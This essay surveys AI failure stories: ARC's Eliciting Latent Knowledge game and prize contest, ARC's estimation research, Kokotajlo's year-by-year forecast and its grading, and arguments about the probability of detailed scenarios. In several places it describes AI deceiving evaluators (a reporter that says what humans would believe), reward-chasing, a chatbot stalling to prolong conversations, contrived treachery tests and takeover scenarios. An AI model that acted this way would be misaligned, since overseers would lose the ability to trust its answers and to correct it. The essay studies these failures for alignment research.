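The story has no dates or companies. Christiano and colleagues filled in two details of their imagined world: how the predictor works and how the people who label the training data answer questions. They assumed both use a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. They left out details such as who is president in 2024 because these don't affect whether the training strategy works. A vignette for a general audience would need much of what they omitted.

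They also recast the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it produces the wrong reporter. The builder may ask for more detail and then argue that the case is inconsistent. To win, the breaker has to show that the AI understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it had the information to do better. This partly answers Shah's complaint, because a false answer about a diamond is a much more definite bad ending than a catastrophe in some circumstance nobody thought of.

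The report plays many rounds of this game. The main ones are below.

| Strategy | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels what really happened | A reporter that imitates the onlookers gets these cases wrong | The reporter imitates an extremely thorough human thinker, who spots every human trick but misses one based on physics that no human knows |
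| AI assistants help people do science, so that they understand more tricks | People can label harder cases correctly | Gradient descent finds some knowledge more cheaply than science does, so the vault's AI stays ahead unless developers spend far more on the assistants |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best (imitative generalisation) | People now have the knowledge that the AI has | The best model has nothing in it that corresponds to "diamond" |
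| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts seems simpler than imitating a whole person | If the predictor is big enough, translation becomes the more complicated job |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may take a fixed amount of work, while translation gets slower as the predictor grows |
| Penalise reporters that use the last stages of the predictor's work | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the footage | A robber rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before what is true |
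| Penalise answers that don't fit together across many cases | Lies are hard to keep consistent | The reporter learns to pass the consistency checks |

The third row is the repaired story about atoms. By the end of the year, Christiano and colleagues saw the atoms as just one example of a mismatch, and not a very likely one. They worried most about a mismatch that nobody could describe neatly, and pointed to the many computations inside existing language models that researchers can't interpret.

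The stories in the table are not equally strong. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty for slowness might still work with a cleverly chosen set of training cases, and they called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They had first believed that the core of the problem was finding any training signal that favored the translator. After these rounds, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

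Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The three were hopeful that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to a solution, or would at least understand why one was so hard to find. They urged other alignment researchers to take up the game.

### Could anyone else play?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested this by offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Holden Karnofsky, the grant-maker who had proposed nearcasting, urged people to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), which described the task as finding ways to get an AI to tell the truth in a contrived hypothetical situation. He also entered himself. ARC judged his entries worth $15,000 but couldn't pay him because he was on its board.

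The Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed. The judges then published new counterexamples, grouped by type of proposal, which covered about 90% of the entries.

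One family of proposals would penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief carries out a series of robberies, each time raising a screen in front of the camera, and takes one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe. To penalise that jump, developers would have to measure how much the world has changed by looking inside the predictor. ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" would barely alter the text but greatly change the world it describes. With such a predictor, the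 direct translator's answers would jump instead.

Other entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by checking whether it resembled a program that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a simulator with scrambled code, which this test would miss. Many cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so that it gives the same answers but reveals nothing else about how it works.

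Other people could use the method on the builder's side. They produced dozens of strategies that survived the published stories, and most of them came up with approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Strangers would have been unlikely to arrive at the same ideas if the game had depended on Christiano's private intuitions.

The contest is weaker evidence about the breaker's side. A few entries contained counterexamples that were new to ARC, but ARC's own staff decided which stories were plausible, and they admitted that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and that their standards shifted halfway through. Their rough rule was that a proposal got an honourable mention at most if they could defeat it without assuming anything new about the world, and could win a prize if they needed a further pessimistic assumption. This treats plausibility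 as a matter of degree, which is more informative than asking whether a story is plausible at all, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions are new. Shah's difficulty remained for anyone who wanted to try the exercise without ARC as judge. An outsider could acquire ARC's judgement by joining its staff, as Jacob Hilton did. He won prizes for a proposal of his own and another he wrote with Holly Mandel, and is now ARC's vice-president of research.

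### From stories to theorems

No one found a worst-case solution by the end of 2022, but work on the problem did spread beyond ARC. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project that studies real models because the usual approach of questioning a model may not recover what it has learned.

The stage that Christiano had hoped for in his comparison with cryptography began to arrive in June 2026, when *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vault with a formal model. The model is built from causal influence diagrams, which show what causes what, what an AI can observe when it makes a decision, and what its reward depends on. In the paper's running example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, the AI can infer an answer,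 but the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward they give can't depend on it directly. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

From this they proved that no training strategy that works by feedback and depends only on how the AI behaves is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Such a strategy can't distinguish between AIs that are equally capable under all conditions, so it may produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept.

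The theorem formalizes the argument about the two reporters, with definitions and a proof. It is also the nearest anyone has come to Christiano's second kind of victory, a general reason why a whole class of algorithms fails. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover strategies that look inside the AI, which Christiano and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that a solution would need to do. Their penalties for complexity and slowness were attempts to do this.

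ARC's own research now focuses on how neural networks work internally. Christiano, who had headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how trained networks work, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and train against those predictions. Nobody can currently work out from a language model's weights how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem, though the rate can be measured by running the model many times.

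Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, motivate this work with a simple alignment scheme. Build a detector *C* that marks each output of a model *M* as catastrophic (1) or not (0). Then search for the inputs *x* that trigger it most often, while training the model to trigger it as little as possible:

minimise over *M*, maximise over *D*: the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) for inputs *x* drawn from *D*

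This kind of test can only catch failures that turn up in the search. A model that misbehaves once in a trillion cases could pass every trial and still cause a disaster after release. ARC therefore wants to estimate the rate of catastrophes from the model's weights, without first needing to find an example of one.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer (June 2026), describes how far the Alignment Research Center had got with this. The work rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that, for any network design, some method of estimating average behaviour from the weights does at least as well as running random trials. The average is taken across networks with random weights. ARC's best result is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than trials do. Trained networks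 are harder because training puts structure into the weights that a random network doesn't have. Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it.

The stories still influence ARC's plan. Its estimators must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, because a model like the human simulator can be right in every checked case and could still be wrong in others. If training could produce a network whose weights were scrambled like the program from the contest, inspecting them afterwards would be hopeless, so ARC intends to record each piece of structure as it forms during training.

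Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the vault example, has made the least progress. It would flag cases in which a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as when the camera shows a diamond because of a picture rather than the real diamond. Winer reported that nobody had stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold. ARC still publicises criticism of its own ideas. Hilton's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends three critical posts by a former colleague, David Matolcsi, including one about anomaly detection.

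The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has asked entrants in its latest contest to improve on its estimation algorithms for random networks. A computer can measure the error of these estimates, so entrants no longer depend on ARC's judgment of what is plausible.

Five years on, the record also shows how much the worst-case standard rejects. Human feedback was the first algorithm that Christiano broke, and AI companies went on to use it in nearly every major language model. He had helped to create it; a profile by METR, an AI-testing organisation that began as a project of ARC, credits him with leading the research on an early paper about learning from human preferences. In *Returning to ARC*, he can still explain how each main type of current alignment research might fail, yet he gives only a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A failure story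 of this kind identifies a weak point in a plan but not the odds that it will matter, and Christiano never claimed otherwise.

Christiano writes that evidence from the last few years has made one failure story look more likely, in which models penalised for bad behaviour still chase reward and just try harder to avoid the penalty. In November 2026 he told the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping it under control.

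He is less hopeful about ARC's answer than he was about the game in 2021, though the two bets are different. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The plan requires that good explanations of neural networks exist, which he thinks is very likely, and that they are not much harder to find than the networks themselves, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He now believes the large majority of alignment work should go toward building scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016, and a little toward fundamentally new methods such as ARC's. If ARC's bet is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

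## What does writing the future year by year reveal?

Christiano starts from an algorithm and a bad outcome and looks for a path between them. Other researchers started from the present and wrote forward year by year. They wanted to know whether their general views about AI would remain coherent when they had to say what happens in 2024 and what follows from it in 2025.

Near the end of Lucas Perry's podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), Buck Shlegeris asked for a story that gives world GDP in every year until an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He could manage a consistent version only for a very fast takeoff. Shah, the other guest, liked the idea but said he couldn't do it either, because he didn't know economics.

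Earlier in the same conversation, Shlegeris had put the chance of a gradual takeoff at about 70%, so he could not describe the kind of future he thought most likely. A very fast takeoff is easier to write about because little changes until the end. In a gradual takeoff, as Shlegeris understood it, the world has already become very strange before anyone builds human-level AI, and the author has to work out how it got that way.

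Giving a GDP figure for each year makes it hard to skip over how the economy grows. Suppose an author believes that AI will make the world economy ten times larger in twelve years. Growth then has to average about 21% a year (1.21^12 ≈ 10), compared with roughly 3% in ordinary times. The author has to decide which years grow fastest, who builds the factories and power stations in time, and why governments that can see the figures don't step in. People can argue about "gradual takeoff" in general without answering these questions.

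Shlegeris's difficulty made him notice a gap in his own view that wasn't apparent from his 70% estimate. It doesn't show that a gradual takeoff is unlikely, since he may just not have known enough economics.

### The workshop

AI Impacts listed checks of this kind first among five purposes for its vignettes project. It also hoped to develop better intuitions, notice themes that recur across stories, illustrate a wider range of futures to make people's thinking less biased, and keep a collection for others to use.

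At the June 2021 workshop, participants criticised the implausible parts of one another's drafts, revised the drafts, and repeated the process. Kokotajlo gave two sample objections in his invitation. A reader might ask whether the US government would do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations had promised each other not to build AI agents. Participants didn't need literary skill or realistic views, and they could come just to criticise.

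Readers can raise such objections only if a draft has definite steps. In a comment on the invitation, one reader posted a vignette in which AI learns to generate irresistible ideologies. Neighbours fight small civil wars, loyalists replace researchers, chip-making declines and people lose the technology. After many stagnant years, they are ready for science again. The vignette has no dates, countries or companies, so a chip engineer or a historian would have trouble finding a particular step to dispute.

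The project aimed to reduce bias, but AI Impacts had "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios", and volunteers from one online community are likely to write about what that community already worries about. The project also stayed small, with only two workshops listed when AI Impacts updated its page in August 2022.

### One year at a time

The workshop's best-known product is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given", he was making a chain of guesses about

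P(2022), P(2023 | 2022), P(2024 | 2022 and 2023), and so on.

He didn't attach numbers to these. He aimed to write a story for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

One of his reasons was that authors write most stories backwards from the ending. An author who needs an AI to black out Europe in January 2036 will have the grid operators lay off their dispatchers by 2033, whether or not real operators would. Reality runs forwards and, he wrote, "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point in an argument". He also thought that serious discussion of the future was too abstract, with people debating when GDP would accelerate or whether one AI project or several would lead. Christiano's stories were closer to what he wanted, but they lacked dates and numbers.

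The method is easiest to follow in the story's account of what he called bureaucracies, programs that combine many calls to a language model, each doing part of a job. If a user asks for a USB stick, one part of the program might search for options, compare prices and make the purchase. In the story's 2022, people dream of such assistants, but the programs are barely useful. By 2024, models write notes to themselves as they work, but they get distracted and start writing gibberish. In 2025, developers lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer inside better-designed bureaucracies, and by 2026 the assistants work.

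Some of the numbers are also calculated from others. Kokotajlo adapted forecasts by Ajeya Cotra. In his version, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a giant model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the price of computation also falls tenfold. Training therefore becomes a hundred times cheaper, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

Kokotajlo found the story hard to write. To keep it realistic, he repeatedly had to stop and ask what would happen next, and he was struck by how little he knew. At many points he decided that a step seemed implausible, but kept it because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on. The main text doesn't mark these steps, so readers can't tell which ones they are.

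His expectations about the ending still influenced him when he wrote forwards. His median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was then about 2029. He later described the trends and models behind that estimate as the story's skeleton, and the story itself as the flesh on its bones.

Readers soon found mistakes. The story describes chatbots in 2022 as a shallow amusement that some people will pay for. The day after posting it, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and brought in $420 million a year. He added a dated note and left the original text unchanged. He had also written that by 2024 most of America would get its news from Twitter, Reddit and the like. Katja Grace pointed out that many Americans over forty relied on television, radio and print, and that many people who read news online went straight to news sites. He added that he had probably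 exaggerated.

The first version also lacked the figures that Shlegeris had asked for, although Kokotajlo quoted the request in his introduction. One reader asked what GDP growth looked like in this world. In a draft summary for his newsletter, Shah described the story as qualitative and said it didn't forecast things like world GDP or the computation used in the most expensive training run. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant to be more quantitative, and added both.

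The reader who asked about GDP growth also doubted that the internet would split into separate political territories so soon. Kokotajlo conceded that a complete set of right-wing online services by 2024 or so was probably too bold, and that he should think more about it, but he left the separate internets in the story. By 2026 that prediction was one of the story's clearest mistakes. An author who builds each year on the ones before it ought to rewrite all the later years after correcting an early one, but few authors will do that for a blog post.

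### How much of it came true

In February 2025 Jonny Spicer graded the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of the 35 predictions he found, he judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share he judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Early the next year, Collier (2026) went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, for the magazine Asterisk.

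| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
| 2024: the largest training run takes about 5×10^25 operations | Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 3×10^25 |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | The factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
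| 2024–2026: AI propaganda spreads, and the internet splits into four territories with their own censorship | AI had much less visible effect on politics, and the split didn't happen |
| 2025: developers run models for longer, in bureaucracies | Models reason at length before answering, and developers build agents around them |
| 2025: AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and the same technology leads to assistants | An AI called Cicero played well in 2022, and agents came from other kinds of training |
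| 2026: AI assistants do serious economic work | They do |

The technical predictions seemed more accurate to Spicer than those about society. Kokotajlo's explanation to Collier of how he foresaw AI agents suggests why. He started with a model that predicts text and kept asking what the obvious next step was. Developers could train the model to write text, then let it write notes on the way to an answer, then have several copies check one another's work. Each step depended on the one before it, and writing year by year suits that kind of sequence best. Kokotajlo thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

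Propaganda depended much more on what companies and politicians chose to do. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to be steering public debate through moderation. He assumed they would continue with better tools and that their opponents would build a separate internet in response. Instead, many companies became more neutral and some came to support Donald Trump. Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about the scale of AI propaganda, but he isn't sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

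Collier remarked that many people who made bold predictions about AI in 2021 were worried about misinformation. The vignette about irresistible ideologies is based on the same worry. AI Impacts had hoped recurring themes would show researchers where to look, but a theme can also recur because the writers made the same mistake.

Kokotajlo expected developers to train language models on Diplomacy, a war game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, and then on many video games. This would produce assistants that could also play alongside their users. The assistants arrived roughly on time, but developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. Processing live video turned out to be very expensive and would have brought in little extra revenue, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. This sort of mistake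 matters more in a failure story than in a forecast, because someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to know what training produces the dangerous system, and they can't learn that from a correct arrival date.

The prediction closest to alignment research was that, in 2025, researchers would contrive situations in which an AI seems able to profit from treachery. In the story, some of the AIs press a "kill all humans" button, and journalists cover it excitedly. But hardly anyone is shocked, because people can also contrive situations in which the AIs refuse to press the button or explain that Islam is true. Collier said that plenty of such tests, and arguments about what they meant, did follow in 2025. Kokotajlo described the religious example as his control group, because if people can talk an AI into asserting almost anything, the fact that it presses a button may not mean much.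 He briefly tried the example on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. A researcher who read the story in 2021 had four years' warning that such experiments would need a comparison like this to convince anyone.

Neither assessment is a strict test. Spicer spent about an hour on his and relied mostly on intuition. He also had to decide what counted as a prediction, and included the sentence "The hype is building". When he had OpenAI's o3-mini pick out the story's predictions, the model found two he had missed. He reported an average mark of 1.43 out of 2, but his yearly counts give 1.34. He compared the story's mark with the 0.82 Isaac Asimov received in an earlier study of futurists, but warned that Asimov had been looking 36 years ahead on average.

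The two assessments also disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer listed it among the three most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen. Kokotajlo himself said that his predictions about the chip factories weren't quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

People close to Kokotajlo did much of the scoring. Collier's interview is partly Kokotajlo's assessment of himself, though she pressed him on the failures. Spicer worked independently, but he changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish the scenario AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed exceptions, including propaganda and the date of the Diplomacy result.

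Even a perfect score wouldn't show that writing year by year made the story accurate. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the story about right when it came out, so part of its success may reflect what insiders already believed. One reader got some striking things right without writing a story, in a plain list of predictions for the same years that he or she wrote in half an hour and posted in reply. The reader predicted that models would pass the bar exam in 2023, as GPT-4 did, and that Musk would return to building AI that year, as he did with xAI. The reader also predicted that the best models would still score around 40% in 2024 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but they scored far higher. Nobody has graded the list as Spicer graded the story.

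### A question the story raised

Kokotajlo's best example of what the method gave him is the question of how chatbots will learn to talk about their own feelings, desires and politics. The last part of his story covers this under the name "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx's term for workers coming to see their common position. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and they ask about these subjects millions of times a day. The chatbots learn to give the answers that earn approval. When an answer offends people, they share screenshots and the company adjusts the training. Inconsistent answers are embarrassing, so training favours a single narrative.

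Kokotajlo guessed that chatbots would not simply deny having feelings, because users would find that boring. In the story, they talk about what is painful and pleasant for them, call the status quo unjust and express hope for a world in which humans and AIs live in harmony. Some companies try to stop this, but users get around the rules by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain.

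He told Collier that he didn't think to ask what chatbots would say about themselves until he reached that part of the story while writing it. This is one author's memory of his thinking almost five years later, and people had wondered about machine consciousness long before 2021, but the text gives his account some support. In the story, chatbots are a novelty in 2022. By 2024 there is a stereotype of the lonely man who thinks his chatbot is conscious, and in 2025 researchers ask the models whether they are aligned. By 2026 so many people are having such conversations that an author has to decide what the chatbots answer. An ordinary forecaster, who estimates the probability of an event by a given date, needs someone to have thought of the event first.

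His answer to the question was less successful. Companies did begin by training models to deny having feelings, and users did resent it. But in October 2023 Kokotajlo reversed his prediction. He had expected competition to push companies towards more interesting chatbots, then realised that a handful of large companies would control the best models and could resist the pressure. He thought he could probably have worked this out in 2021 with more thought. More recently, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its models to have, and xAI promoted its chatbot Grok as a truth-seeker, which made him wonder whether he had been right the first time. In the interview he called the prediction partly right and partly wrong.

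He also missed a feedback loop in which users post striking conversations online, the posts enter the training data of later models, and those models produce more such conversations. Collier's closest real example was "spiralism", a wave of mystical exchanges between users and chatbots in 2025. Kokotajlo said he didn't deserve the same credit for that.

### The missing year

The published story ends in 2026, before any catastrophe. In a review he added around the end of 2022, Kokotajlo wrote that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, wanted to get the earlier years online, and never went back to the draft. The story also omits the years that Shlegeris found hard. AI has no visible effect on world GDP growth in any year it covers, so Kokotajlo never had to describe an economy in which growth takes off.

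A good forecasting record for 2022 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence about failure stories. It suggests Kokotajlo understood where the technology was heading, but doesn't show he was right about what a misaligned AI would do. He worried that readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the story reasonable without noticing what would come next. He asked them to name any ability an AI would need to take over, or to speed up AI research, that the story didn't already include in at least a weak form. A long exchange followed about whether machines could dismantle the planet Mercury to build solar collectors without melting.

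A sceptic who accepts that all the abilities are there could still question the alignment failures, because those in the published years are trivial. In 2024, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, and it starts stalling to keep people talking. The developers fix the reward as soon as they notice. The 2027 chapter would have had to explain why fixes like that stop working.

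## If a detailed story is almost certainly wrong, why write one?

Kokotajlo never published his 2027 chapter, and few other people had published anything like it. At the end of April 2021, during a two-day question-and-answer session, the alignment researcher Neel Nanda asked Christiano why people had written so little about concrete threat models for AI catastrophe. Christiano, in *AMA*, offered five guesses:

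1. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people prefer vaguer accounts that might be true.
2. It isn't clear what anyone would do with a story. Most researchers have some more specific plan for being useful and would rather work on that.
3. Somebody with the right background will see that any story written in a reasonable time is wrong. This is demoralising, especially if other people then use the mistake to attack the author's whole view.
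4. Writing a story is hard and takes a long time.
5. Many of the people most interested in the future of AI expect a very fast takeoff. That leaves less to describe, and they may feel that most of it has been said.

The second guess surprised Nanda, who had assumed that researchers chose their work based on a threat model. Christiano answered that most of them do have expectations, for instance about how explicitly an AI will represent its preferences or how well people will understand it. A story commits its author to many such expectations at once, so it is more likely to be wrong than any one of them.

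Four of the five guesses explain why people don't get round to writing stories, but the first could be a reason not to write them.

### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has about an 11% chance of coming true. If each step is 95% likely, the chance is about 60%, and if each is 50% likely, it is about one in a thousand. The story about Ballast, the program that runs Europe's power grids, also specifies a city, a month, nineteen countries and an eleven-week blackout, so its chance of happening exactly as written is practically zero.

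Readers tend not to notice that a story becomes less probable as it gains detail. A claim that several things are all true can't be more probable than any one of them, and judging it to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had marched against nuclear power. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

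They found the same error in judgements about the future. In April 1982 they asked students in Vancouver to estimate the chance of events in 1983. One group considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and gave it 2.2% on average. Another considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and gave it 3.1%. That July they asked a similar question of people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union put it at 0.14%. Those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations put the pair at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

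Details that supply a cause or a motive are especially persuasive. Another group read about Mr P., a smuggler under investigation, and ranked possible police conclusions by likelihood. They ranked "he killed an employee" below "he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police", even though the first covers every possible motive. Failure stories are full of causes and motives, since the point of writing them is to explain why each thing happens. Those explanations let an expert check the story, but they also make it more convincing to everyone else than it should be.

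*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) advises people who write about the future to take each detail separately and ask how anyone knows it. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that starts when China breaks an arms agreement, a listener should ask why it is China. Yudkowsky also suggests scoring claims by their "absurdity", the negative logarithm of their probability, because absurdities add up. A claim with a probability of one half has an absurdity of one bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth has four. A step that is 80% likely has an absurdity of only about a third of a bit, but ten of them add up to 3.2 bits, which is equivalent to the same 11% probability as before.

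A month later, Yudkowsky gave a second warning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A storyteller can't say "I don't know", which he showed by writing an unreadable scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. He also thought that a story shapes the discussion that follows it. People who begin with *The Matrix* ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, and skip the harder job of working out which possibilities deserve attention. This happens even when nobody believes the film, because people treat it like a historical case from another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this when somebody cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware before remembering that the character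 was fictional.

### What a story can establish anyway

Hardly anyone who writes a failure story is predicting those exact events. A commenter called Richard pointed out under Yudkowsky's essay that people who write detailed futures usually mean that something like this will happen. *Frankenstein*, for example, warns about reckless experiments without forecasting a monster. Richard conceded that some readers will take the details as predictions.

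*Burdensome Details*, an Alignment Forum reference page with the same title as the essay, notes that details about which one makes no claim "can be summed over". The engineer who finds the copies of Ballast could work in Rotterdam, Lyon or Gdańsk. The chance that the story happens in some city is the sum of its chances in each, so if the author makes no claim about the city, naming one doesn't make the claim less likely. Steps that nothing else could replace still make the story less likely. If it depends on a grid without human dispatchers, and regulators would never allow one, it couldn't happen in any of these cities.

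A story can also work as an existence proof. Someone who thinks there is no route from a scheduling program to a catastrophe has to find a fault in the route described or change their mind. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities, but accepted that they can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Nick Tarleton, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, used this to defend the forecasters in Istanbul. If none of them had thought of Poland beforehand, those whose question mentioned it had learned of a likely cause and could reasonably give a higher probability. The other group's estimate would then be too low because they had failed to imagine that cause. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire et al., 2018) also argues against calling such judgments fallacies, but makes an exception for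 cases of pure chance, such as rolling dice, from which people learn nothing.

A third commenter, Hastings, gave a number well over a hundred digits long and claimed that it had a factor beginning with 2. Checking that would take a computer years. Then he named the factor, which anyone can check with one division. The second claim is more specific, but a careful reader would be more confident in it. Someone replied that the new information comes from the division, and that anyone who does it must become just as confident in the first claim. An existence proof raises the probability of the general claim in the same way, to at least that of the example. But nobody can check a story about 2035 so easily. A power engineer can check parts of it, and the rest remains a matter of judgement.

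Several stories together can be much more likely than any one of them. If twenty stories are mutually exclusive and each has a 1% chance, the chance that one of them happens is 20%. Two stories that differ only in which company trains the AI may be technically exclusive, but an author who gives each of them the full 1% is probably counting the same danger twice. 1% is also far too high for any story taken word for word, so each has to represent a group of similar stories.

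It also helps to write several stories, because a remedy for one failure may make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) recommends considering different scenarios for this reason. For example, restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might prevent some disasters, but it would also concentrate power in their hands.

The low probability of a detailed story isn't a problem for Christiano's method of testing algorithms, which only requires the story to be plausible. Probability does matter when someone has to decide how many resources to put into a fix.

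Even a story its author doesn't believe can save work later. In the same question-and-answer session, somebody asked Christiano to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and explain why. He answered by correcting *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had published that spring. In his best guess, developers don't even use the best methods they have, and AI systems make poor long-run predictions. He also expects no elaborate moment when machines seize the sensors. Instead, things go wrong gradually while everyone yells about it, and the remaining problems are fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. He could explain this in four short points because his readers already had the story he was correcting.

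### Many ways to fail

Stories can also lead readers to underestimate a risk. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios tend to overestimate outcomes that come about through one chain of likely steps. They tend to underestimate outcomes that can come about in many separate ways, each unlikely, such as the failure of a careful plan. If AI catastrophe can also come about in many unlikely ways, a sceptic who reads one story and finds it far-fetched will underestimate the danger.

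Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks it is of the second kind. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to walk a tightrope and thread a needle on its way to catastrophe. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he answered that survival was the narrow target. (A claim is disjunctive if any one of several things would make it true.) He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, and gave a list of things that must go right, under three headings:

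- **The world.** Some way of using early AGI to prevent disaster has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
- **The technical work.** Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation.** The team that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must not split up or leak what it knows.

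The same ten-step arithmetic applies to survival. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance given the others, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving.

Soares raised the obvious objection himself. These things are correlated, because a civilisation that can manage one of them can probably manage the others. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world turns out to be competent, in which case each of the ten things goes right with a probability of 98%. Otherwise each goes right with a probability of 60%. Averaged over both cases, each has about a 68% chance, and multiplying ten of those together gives 2%. The correct answer is

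0.2 × 0.98^10 + 0.8 × 0.6^10 ≈ 0.17

Nearly all of the 17% comes from the competent world, so adding items to the list would not lower it much unless they were hard even for that world. Soares accepted this, writing that his estimate could never fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He said this was the one variable that could defeat his argument, and he thought the response to COVID-19 had shown how low that competence was.

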